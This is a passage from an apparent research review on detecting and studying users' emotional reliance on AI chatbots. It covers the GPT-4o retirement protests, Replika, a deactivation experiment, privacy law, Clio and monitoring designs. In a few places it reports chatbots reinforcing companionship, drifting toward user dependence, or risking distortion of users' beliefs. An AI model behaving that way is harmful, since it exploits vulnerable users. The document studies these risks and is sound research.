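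The relational share may also be too low, because it seems to leave out posts coded as treating the model as more than a tool. Judging from the published agreement figures, both readers gave that code to about 426 posts, more than the 402 in the whole relational group. Including them would raise the relational share to at least 35%.

These figures don't show how many GPT-4o users were distressed. People chose whether to post, and the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, with ten accounts writing 28% of the posts. As Lai points out, people also write public posts for an audience, and these users had a reason to sound desperate because they wanted OpenAI to reverse its decision.

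Some users were angry because they were given no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of friendship and grief. Counting every angry post as separation distress would therefore overstate how attached users were.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, so advance notice did not prevent a backlash. A language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts and found that 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% cited users' rights.

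Wu found relational reasons in about 15% of all the posts clear enough to code, roughly half of Lai's 27%. At least some of the difference comes from the definitions, because Wu counted a relationship only when the user gave it as a reason for keeping the model. Practical and emotional reliance overlapped. Among posts that cited personalised help or a history of working together, 63% also cited trust or the relationship.

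### Japanese and English posts

The language people write in may affect how much attachment they seem to show. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, mostly from X. Attachment was the main category for 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) but 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company.

Naito and a language model sorted the posts separately, and Naito settled their disagreements. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but they disagreed about 27 of the 150 posts, so 82% is their simple rate of agreement and kappa would be about 0.70. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and ambiguity of tone was more common in Japanese. If all 27 disputed posts were Japanese posts wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese share would fall to 42%. That is an extreme case, so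 the true gap is probably larger than it implies, but the gap could still be well below 40 percentage points.

Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. If that is right, Japanese users may have been more attached to GPT-4o, or equally attached and more willing to express loss in public. The posts don't show which is true. A marker of attachment developed on English chats could therefore flag too many or too few Japanese users, so researchers would need to check it in each language.

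### Had the replacement lost its empathy?

Many protesters said that the newer models were cold. If they were right, some of the distress may have been a reaction to a worse product rather than a sign of attachment. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated system scored the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were almost the same for all three models, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more likely to give unsafe advice.

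This result weakly supports the idea that users missed a particular character more than empathy in general. The study didn't test the full GPT-5, and all three models scored so near the top of the scale that the study may have missed differences users could feel. Each scripted conversation also lasted only ten turns, with no shared history. A user who had spent a year with GPT-4o would have compared the new model's tone, memory and jokes with the old one's, which an empathy score doesn't measure.

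### Grief after personality updates

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared reactions to Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. They classified 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit in the 30 days before and after each change.

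The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users also expressed more sadness and anger about loss, and some wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

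Comparing posts from before and after the updates shows that the updates changed what people wrote, which protest posts alone cannot show. But an unpopular update also changes who posts, because it attracts angry users while contented ones have little to say. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are unrepresentative and that the study measured wording rather than clinical symptoms.

Replika's users may have reacted more strongly because they were closer to their chatbots. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. However, the updates also differed, as Replika's removed a sexual feature without warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance.

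*"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study of about 800 Reddit posts on losing an AI companion, comes closest to testing everyday markers against grief. Personal names, relationship titles and the pronouns "he" and "she" tended to accompany heartbreak. But these words came from the same posts as the grief, written after the loss.

Even dramatic words were ambiguous. Some users who wrote of a companion's "death" were trying to "reincarnate" it on another service, so they did not regard the loss as final.

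One case in the study also shows how discarding role-play could remove the conversations that preceded a user's distress. A married man had played a prince protected by a female knight. He deleted the app because he was worried by how much time he spent in that world, and afterwards he felt empty and broken, although he knew that the knight was only code.

### Two weeks without AI

An experiment can avoid relying on people who choose to post about a loss. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

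Most participants in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) used AI mainly for everyday work tasks, not for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84%, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

The table shows how the 14-day group's results differed from the one-day group's, in standard deviations.

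| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 | No |
| Daily working time | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. A fall of 0.10 would move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3, so their estimates of much smaller effects are imprecise. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), though adjusting for this gave similar results.

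The later fall in loneliness is harder to explain. By then participants could use AI again, and among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The break may have started social habits that lasted. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better.

Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being in the 14-day group, so on average its members showed no sign of separation distress. But the study admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users, and participants knew the break would end. The experiment therefore shows how fairly practical users cope with a short absence, but it provides little evidence about how someone reacts to losing a companion for good.

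A measure that looks only for emotional language would have found very little in these participants' chats, yet giving up AI made them slightly less lonely. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. People can lose this kind of contact without ever confiding in a chatbot, so a lack of emotional wording doesn't show that AI has left their social lives unchanged.

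Asking AI for a recipe is different from turning to it for comfort, though, so we shouldn't conclude that these participants were emotionally reliant without showing it. Measuring their daily time with AI also wouldn't have identified who benefited most, because it was unrelated to the effect on loneliness. The effect was larger for participants who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

### How people's other posts changed

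Users' posts to other people are another source of evidence from outside the chat. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,984 Replika users on Reddit from a year before to a year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who had similar posting histories, including 5,657 who discussed Alexa or Google Assistant and 6,770 who discussed neither.

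Language that classifiers flagged as suggesting loneliness or suicidal thoughts increased among Replika users relative to both comparison groups. Because such language is rare, the differences were large in percentage terms (106% and 63% for loneliness) but small in standard deviations (0.19 and 0.14 for loneliness, 0.12 and 0.19 for suicidal thoughts). Some other results depended on the comparison group. For example, signs of anxiety fell relative to people who discussed voice assistants, but not significantly relative to the other group.

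The date someone joined a Replika forum is also a poor substitute for the date they started using Replika. A person might join after months of use, perhaps because something had gone wrong. The researchers found these users through posts written from January 2023 onward, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play, so for some of them the "after" year probably included that loss. Unless the researchers excluded posts in the Replika forums, some of the change may just reflect that users were writing about a new subject.

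The study therefore can't separate the effects of having a companion from those of losing one, and it didn't include users' chats with Replika. With both kinds of text from the same people, researchers could check whether affection grew in the chats before loneliness grew in their other writing.

### Does earlier wording predict distress?

None of these studies tested whether the way people wrote to an AI before losing it predicted how distressed they were afterwards. The studies of GPT-4o and Replika used public posts and did not include the users' earlier chats. Zhao and colleagues had conversations from before the break, but reported only their topics.

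The most direct test would use a planned retirement like GPT-4o's. Researchers would recruit a broad range of users, not just members of protest forums, and ask them to donate several months of chats from before the announcement. They would count a few markers chosen in advance, such as names the user had given the AI, statements of missing it and requests for comfort, and label role-play separately. Participants would also complete a loneliness scale and the separation-anxiety items from the HAABI bonding questionnaire.

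After the retirement, participants would report their mood and sleep every day for several weeks. The researchers would also record participants' actions, such as paying for another way to reach the old model or trying to recreate its character elsewhere. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) distinguish liking an AI from wanting it, and the two may have different markers, such as "I love our chats" for liking and repeated attempts to get the model back for wanting.

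A comparison group is essential, because people who write emotionally may have more bad weeks even if they keep their chatbot. Ideally the company would retire the model for different participants on randomly chosen dates a few weeks apart, so that some still had it while others didn't. The markers would be useful only if they predicted extra distress in the group that had lost the model, beyond what hours of use, earlier mood and the questionnaires predicted.

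Such a study is feasible. It would need about 350 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 between a marker and later distress, which means recruiting about 430 if a fifth dropped out. Comparing the groups would require more participants. Estimating precision would too, because if only 5% of users were severely distressed, a sample of 350 would include 17 or 18 of them.

The data from the two-week experiment may already allow an easier first test. Zhao and colleagues could score participants' earlier conversations for affectionate and reliant wording, then check whether those who used more of it felt worse during the break. A positive result would be informative even in a group that mostly used the assistant for practical tasks, but a negative one would be weak evidence because so few of the conversations were personal and the most attached users had probably refused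 to take part.

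## What do privacy and data protection allow?

Any study that links people's private chats to their distress has to hold very sensitive records, and deleting names doesn't make them safe. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that over 70% of queries in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, contain details that could identify someone. Software can remove many of these details, but it can't remove the words associated with attachment anxiety in their own study, such as "I" and "my", and leave a usable text. A student who asks ChatGPT about an essay may therefore reveal a fear of abandonment without choosing to.

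A stranger may work out who wrote an anonymous text, and a company that already knows the writer may infer something private about them. Removing names gives some protection against the stranger but none against the company, because it holds the writer's account.

Writing style can reveal who wrote a text. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined measurements of style with a language model and identified who wrote news articles with high accuracy. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) points out that hiding style is a different task from removing personal details. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a language model rewrite blog posts and reviews to disguise the writers' habits, which cut the F1 score of author-identification programs by 60–70%. But rewriting may also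 destroy the pronouns and emotion words that researchers studying linguistic markers want to count, so they would have to score the original text first and share only the rewritten version.

What people write about can identify them too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them (67%), at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most, but by the researchers' own judgement, the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Months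 of chats with a companion app would probably contain at least as many clues.

Researchers have therefore tried to limit who sees the chats. Their choices also determine what they can measure.

| Study | Who read the chats | Could researchers follow one person over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, ChatGPT platform data | Nobody | Yes |
| *Who's in Charge?* | One person read 50 conversations that users had rated | No |
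| Karnam and colleagues | The researchers, with donors' consent | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The researchers, with donors' consent | Only as far as the donated transcript went |

### Keeping the labels and not the text

Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on ChatGPT conversations automatically and stored only the resulting labels. They then matched the labels with survey answers using each person's internal user identifier. They report that they did not use the identifier to link this information to any other data about the person.

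This protects users from curious staff, but the labels alone are revealing. For example, a table might show that one user often seeks comfort from ChatGPT, prefers it to people and fears becoming addicted. That is a psychological profile, and the company can trace the identifier to an account. If the table leaked along with the identifiers, it would expose the user almost as much as if the messages had leaked too.

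The design also prevents researchers from investigating odd results, such as the loneliness classifier's suspiciously high activation rate. They could probably have explained it by reading 50 of the flagged conversations, but they had ruled out doing so.

### Clio: reporting only on groups

Anthropic's system, Clio, goes further and hides individuals from the analyst altogether. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

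1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio turns the answers into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and uses them to group the conversations.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
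5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio sorted 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Tamkin and colleagues also checked its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries.

The 94% accuracy figure applies to topics, not feelings. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the original tests did not cover judgments of users' emotional state and that nobody should cite the accuracy figures to support such judgments. *Who's in Charge?*, which used Clio, did check its attachment ratings, but only on conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down.

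Anthropic encountered the same problem when it opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers. Three groups each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and one of them, at Oxford, asked how people feel while using Claude. The researchers wrote the questions but saw only group summaries and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that labelling errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all results for one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

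A model that must answer a question about every conversation will give an answer even when there is no evidence for one. In Anthropic's example, a model asked what users think of running might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is a seated activity. Asking "how attached is this user?" would carry the same risk unless the model could answer "no sign".

Group results can still leak information. If a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as low in frustration and 29% as medium, a reader can deduce that one was high, even if the system suppressed that figure. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone. It gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published summaries, and the team could not. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes extracting medical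 details from artificial chats in a local copy of Clio, and disputes that the Imperial test rules out such attacks on the real system.

Clio's privacy protections seriously limit research on reliance, because its minimum group sizes remove rare cases and severe attachment is rare. *Who's in Charge?* also cites privacy as its reason for analysing only single transcripts, so its rates can't be converted into numbers of people. OpenAI's design avoids this problem by keeping a record of each person.

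### A mathematical guarantee

Clio relies on several imperfect barriers, in the hope that they won't all fail together. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Such systems add carefully measured randomness, so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. In symbols, for two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *S*,

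Pr[result from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from *D*′ is in *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a result that had a 1% chance without someone's record can have at most a 2.7% chance with it.

The strength of the protection depends heavily on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, the multiplier for a person with ten conversations rises from e to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no useful protection. The guarantee would be weakest for the heaviest users, whom research on reliance most needs to study. Treating a person's whole history as one record solves this but requires more randomness, which hides rare behaviour even more.

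*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) explains that Google has used Urania to study requests for AI-generated images that its analysts were not allowed to view. Urania's privacy guarantee limits what the results reveal about any one record, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are correct.

### Donated chats and local models

Data donation lets researchers check the labels, because donors agree to have their chats read. Karnam and colleagues relied on Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In practice the method also works outside Europe, since 149 of the 300 donors lived in the United States. Donors received $5 for their conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and optional files.

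The researchers did not collect the file with names, phone numbers and email addresses, but they acknowledge that the conversations may still identify people. They keep the data on secure servers and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. Deletion protects donors but prevents anyone from rechecking the labels later. Donors also cannot consent for the other people whose private lives appear in their messages, such as a partner who had an affair.

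Karnam and colleagues labelled the chats with GPT-4o, a model from the company with which participants had already shared them. Nguyen and colleagues instead kept the chats on their own machines by using open models. This interferes least with checking, because the team could compare every label with the text and anyone can keep an exact copy of an open model. It doesn't protect donors from a stolen laptop or a careless researcher. Commercial models can become unavailable to researchers. Annamalai and colleagues, for example, couldn't test Clio with its original summarising model because Anthropic had withdrawn it.

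### What the GDPR says about inferred feelings

Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, interests or behaviour. Scoring a user for emotional reliance fits that definition, so Wang and colleagues understate the law's reach when they write that it focuses mainly on explicit identifying information. The GDPR allows profiling, but a company needs a legal basis for it, has to inform users, and must let them object if it relies on its own "legitimate interests". Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Labelling chats for a study is unlikely to count as such a decision, but closing someone's account because of a label might.

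The rules for health data are much stricter. Article 9 prohibits processing data about a person's physical or mental health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research that EU or national law permits with safeguards.

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted this prohibition broadly in three cases:

- In 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, it held that a partner's name is sensitive data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation.
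- In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
- In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer is the one who will take them.

The Meta ruling is especially important for error-prone classifiers because a company can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its label may be wrong.

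The Court does not appear to have ruled on emotional reliance, so whether it counts as health data is uncertain. A label for suicidal thoughts is almost certainly health data. A label for "problematic use" may well be, particularly if it follows the psychiatric criteria for addiction. Fondness for a chatbot probably isn't health data. Attachment anxiety is hard to place because it is associated with distress but is a personality trait, not an illness.

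The GDPR still applies to a study that publishes only group results, because a model has to process each person's conversation to produce them. The results themselves fall outside the law if they are anonymous. According to Anthropic's appendix, draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set three conditions for anonymity. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it with other information about them, or infer anything specific about them. Clio's summaries are designed to meet these conditions. A table with a row of labels for each user would fail the first.

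Users may also have a right to see such labels. The Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and a classifier's label for a user seems comparable. The files that donors in Karnam and colleagues' study could get from OpenAI included chats, ratings and uploads, but the researchers list no file of psychological labels.

### Does the AI Act's emotion rule cover typed text?

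The EU's AI Act almost certainly doesn't prohibit measuring emotional reliance from users' wording. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

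The word "behavioural" is open to interpretation, since writing style is a kind of behaviour. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, a system that infers emotion from written text is not using biometric data, but one that infers it from how a person types, such as their keystrokes, is. Counting how often someone writes "I" concerns the text, so it appears to be permitted, whereas measuring how long they hesitate before sending a message would not be. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court could disagree.

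Voice is also biometric. A program that detects sadness in a user's tone of voice would be an emotion recognition system, but one that reads only a transcript, as OpenAI's classifiers did, probably would not. The same conversation could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether the software analyses the audio or the transcript.

Other parts of the Act may still apply to what a company does with its conclusions. The Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness or attachment anxiety among them.

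### American state laws

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't apply to consumer chatbots. Some states have passed laws that cover part of what HIPAA leaves out.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closest to the EU Court's approach. It covers information about mental health that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information unless it needs the information to provide a service the person requested. Consumers can sue over violations. The Act exempts some research that an ethics board oversees. California's privacy law treats inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these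 inferences.

Laws written for chatbots are narrower. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts selling or sharing what users write, or using it for advertising, but most general assistants fall outside its definition. Illinois came closest to banning this kind of measurement in the same year, when it prohibited licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states" in their practice. That rule doesn't apply to companion apps that offer no therapy.

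### Should companies profile users' emotions at all?

Wang and colleagues want regulators to consider banning the commercial use of psychological profiles. At a minimum, they would make companies disclose such profiles and let users see and contest them. They fear, for example, that a chatbot could detect when someone needs reassurance and then ask for payment. Companion apps have a motive to do this because they often make money from users' attachment. In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the EU's data protection authorities went further and called for a general ban on using AI to infer emotions, with narrow exceptions such as health and research.

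On the other side, Tamkin and colleagues argue that tests before release can't anticipate every way people will use an AI, so a provider has to study real use to discover harms. Some problems appear only across many accounts. Their tool, Clio, once revealed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. If a new version of a chatbot made thousands of people slightly more reliant on it, that too might not be visible in any one chat. The analysis is also cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

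This is a strong argument for studying groups, but it doesn't settle whether companies should profile individuals. A company can learn from group statistics that its product encourages overreliance, but to help a particular user who is in trouble, someone has to connect a conversation with an account.

For safety work, Anthropic already lets a small number of authorised staff link Clio's results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety runs also omit the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. The company says it takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. Anthropic's help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, states that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. That seems to refer only to research and statistics, and a user who read only that page could easily be misled.

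The evidence on linguistic markers favours a ban on inferring traits from style. Using emotion words to pick out the most anxious quarter of users would be wrong about six times in ten and would expose everyone to profiling, including people who only wanted help with homework. Explicit statements are different because someone who tells an assistant that they can't get through the day without it has chosen to say so, and would probably be less surprised by a response. Some state laws already require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, which is impossible without examining what users write.

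A reasonable rule would let providers respond to explicit statements and study trends in groups, but bar them from using any resulting labels for advertising or to make people use the product more. The GDPR already has a similar limit, which restricts companies from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with those it was collected for. Under this rule, providers would miss people who depend on a chatbot every night but never mention it.

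## Could users' wording feed safety monitoring?

Users' wording could feed safety monitoring, but how accurate the markers need to be depends on how a company uses them. A company might track how common signs of emotional reliance are across its platform, test how a new model replies to reliant messages, or step in when a user seems to be in trouble. It can correct a platform-wide total for known errors, but a mistake about one person is harder to undo. That person may go without help, or a chatbot may suggest they have a problem when they don't.

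### Tracking totals across a platform

A company that only wants a total doesn't need to know which flags are right, as long as it knows how often its classifier errs. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the classifier flags a share *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*) of users. Rearranging this gives the true share:

*b* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a classifier for overreliance has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it flags 5.75% of users. The true share of overreliant users is then 1%. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 5.5%, the true share is only 0.3%, and if it is 4.5%, the true share is 1.7%. When a condition is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimated share severalfold.

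Changes over time are easier to measure than levels. If overreliance rose from 1% to 2% of users, this classifier would flag 6.5% of users instead of 5.75%, and the company would notice the increase even if its estimate of the false-alarm rate were slightly off. This works only if the error rates stay the same. A new classifier would change them, and so might an influx of teenagers who use affectionate words like "bestie" casually.

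Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations offers a reason to track these signs. It mainly examined "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Anthropic found that attachment, reliance and vulnerability all predicted this risk, which increased with the severity of each. However, the same model rated both the signs and the risk from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could easily have scored high on both.

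Tracking can also reveal a problem without explaining it, as with the rise in signs of attachment to and reliance on Claude between late 2024 and late 2025. A company could learn more by giving a new version of its chatbot to randomly chosen users first and comparing their rates of these signs with everyone else's.

### Testing how a model replies

Testing a model depends least on whether the markers are valid, because the tester writes or selects the user's messages and doesn't have to work out whether a real person is attached to the AI. A good reply to "I can't sleep unless I talk to you" should suit someone who means it literally without harming someone who is exaggerating.

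OpenAI added a category called "emotional reliance" to its safety tests in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the test checks whether the model's replies break the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The category is therefore closer to emotional overreliance. Another language model grades the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance in this category rose from 50% to 97% with that month's update.

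OpenAI has since added simulated conversations, in which a program plays a difficult user and adapts to what the model says. These can expose problems that appear only after many exchanges. OpenAI's August 2026 safety report, *GPT-5.6*, gives the share of the model's messages in these conversations that complied with policy. It also gives scores on a separate test of how models treat users under 18.

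| Model | Simulated conversations | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.965 | 0.927 |

Although these scores all look high, the failure rate in simulated conversations rose from 1.1% of messages with the June update to 3.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have a 20% chance of containing at least one bad reply with the older model and a 55% chance with the newer one. OpenAI chose hard cases and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

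OpenAI nevertheless describes the two models as largely comparable, and reports a statistically significant decline only for self-harm. If a failure rate 3.5 times as high could be due to chance, either the reliance test is fairly small or the failures come from a few conversations. OpenAI also compared the models in live use and saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, self-harm or mental health. It plans to investigate why the test and live results disagree. Because such results can disagree, tracking and testing are useful checks on each other.

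OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the next flagship improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in both tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, again includes the simulated conversations and adds a section on a test called MentalHealthBench.

All these scores measure compliance with OpenAI's policy, and reasonable people disagree about what a good reply is. Platformer criticised a reply OpenAI had offered as a good example, because it ended by asking the user what made talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better than talking to people. That question invites a user who may be growing dependent to praise the chatbot and keep talking. Experts sometimes disagree on such cases too. No published study seems to have tested whether compliant replies make users less reliant.

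Outsiders can apply a different standard using INTIMA, a public benchmark that Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues released in 2025. Its 368 prompts cover 31 ways in which users treat an AI as a companion, such as giving it a name. The grader labels each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary, or doing neither. Kaffee and colleagues found that replies reinforcing companionship were much more common than replies maintaining a boundary in all four models they tested, which included Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

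Those models are now old, but the difference in standards still matters. If a user writes "I've decided to call you Juno" and the model answers "I love it!", the reply reinforces companionship under INTIMA but probably breaks no rule against unhealthy dependence. A model could therefore do well on OpenAI's test and badly on INTIMA. INTIMA is better for comparing how companion-like different products are, and OpenAI's test is better for finding replies that few people would defend.

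Users' ratings would be a poor way to grade replies. Anthropic found that rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than usual. The pattern reversed when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment because of the conversation. Training models to maximise immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse.

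### The case for graduated responses

Intervening with an individual user requires much more evidence than tracking or testing does. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should respond in stages, and only when several signs of overreliance appear together and recur. They found that the meaning of a sign depended on what accompanied it, such as distress, deference to the AI's judgment, or a lack of other support. For example, asking a chatbot for comfort every night is more worrying in someone who has stopped answering friends' calls than in someone who still sees friends.

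Most safeguards don't yet work this way. Anthropic said in its account of the disempowerment study that its safeguards operated mainly on individual exchanges and might miss patterns that develop over time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can draw on "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations, but OpenAI reports testing it on self-harm and violence, not on reliance.

A graduated system for reliance could use four rules, with thresholds that a company would have to test:

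- After two hours of continuous use, the app suggests a break, whatever the subject.
- When two different signs of reliance appear in at least three of the past four weeks, the assistant changes how it replies.
- When that pattern occurs together with the user's own report of lost control or harm, the assistant offers a referral to a person or service.
- When a user states an intention to die, the assistant gives crisis information at once, without waiting for a pattern.

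Here is how the rules would apply to an invented user, Nadia, over 15 weeks.

| Week | What Nadia does or writes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After a row with her sister, she asks the assistant to keep her company until she falls asleep | None |
| 2 | She works on a job application for three hours | Break reminder |
| 3 | In a story she is writing, a pilot tells the ship's computer, "I'd be lost without you" | None |
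| 5–7 | She asks for comfort most nights and writes every week that nobody else understands her | Change of reply, in week 7 |
| 8–9 | She makes up with her sister and asks for comfort once | Ordinary replies again, from week 9 |
| 13–15 | She asks for comfort every night and says again that nobody else understands. In week 15 she adds that she tried to stop and couldn't, and that she missed two shifts to keep talking | Referral, in week 15 |

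The break reminder depends only on how long a session lasts, so it involves no judgment about Nadia's feelings and does little harm if she doesn't need it. ChatGPT already has such reminders, as OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes. But they do little against emotional reliance, since Nadia's only long session was about a job, and someone who chats in distress for 20 minutes every night would never see a reminder.

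The change in week 7 should be small. The assistant would still comfort her, but it might ask whether her sister knows how she has been feeling, and it wouldn't ask what makes it a better listener than her friends. If the system has misread her, the slightly different question would do little harm.

A referral is a bigger step, and the best evidence for it is what Nadia herself has said. The assistant could remind her that she mentioned missing two shifts and ask whether she would like to talk to someone about it. It would not need to tell her that she is dependent or to store that label, and she could decline the offer.

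### What repetition can and can't fix

Monitoring can produce far fewer false alarms if it requires repeated signs of reliance. This matters because even when detectors do well on tests with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a much larger share of their flags are wrong in ordinary conversation, where true cases are rare.

Imagine a platform with a million users, of whom 10,000 (1%) are overreliant. Each week a detector flags 60% of the overreliant users and 5% of the others. If its errors are independent from week to week, the chance of flagging an unaffected user in at least three of four weeks is

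4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005

For an overreliant user, the same calculation with 0.6 in place of 0.05 gives 0.48.

| Rule | Overreliant users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one week in four | 9,744 | about 183,600 | 5% |
| At least three weeks in four | 4,752 | about 480 | 91% |
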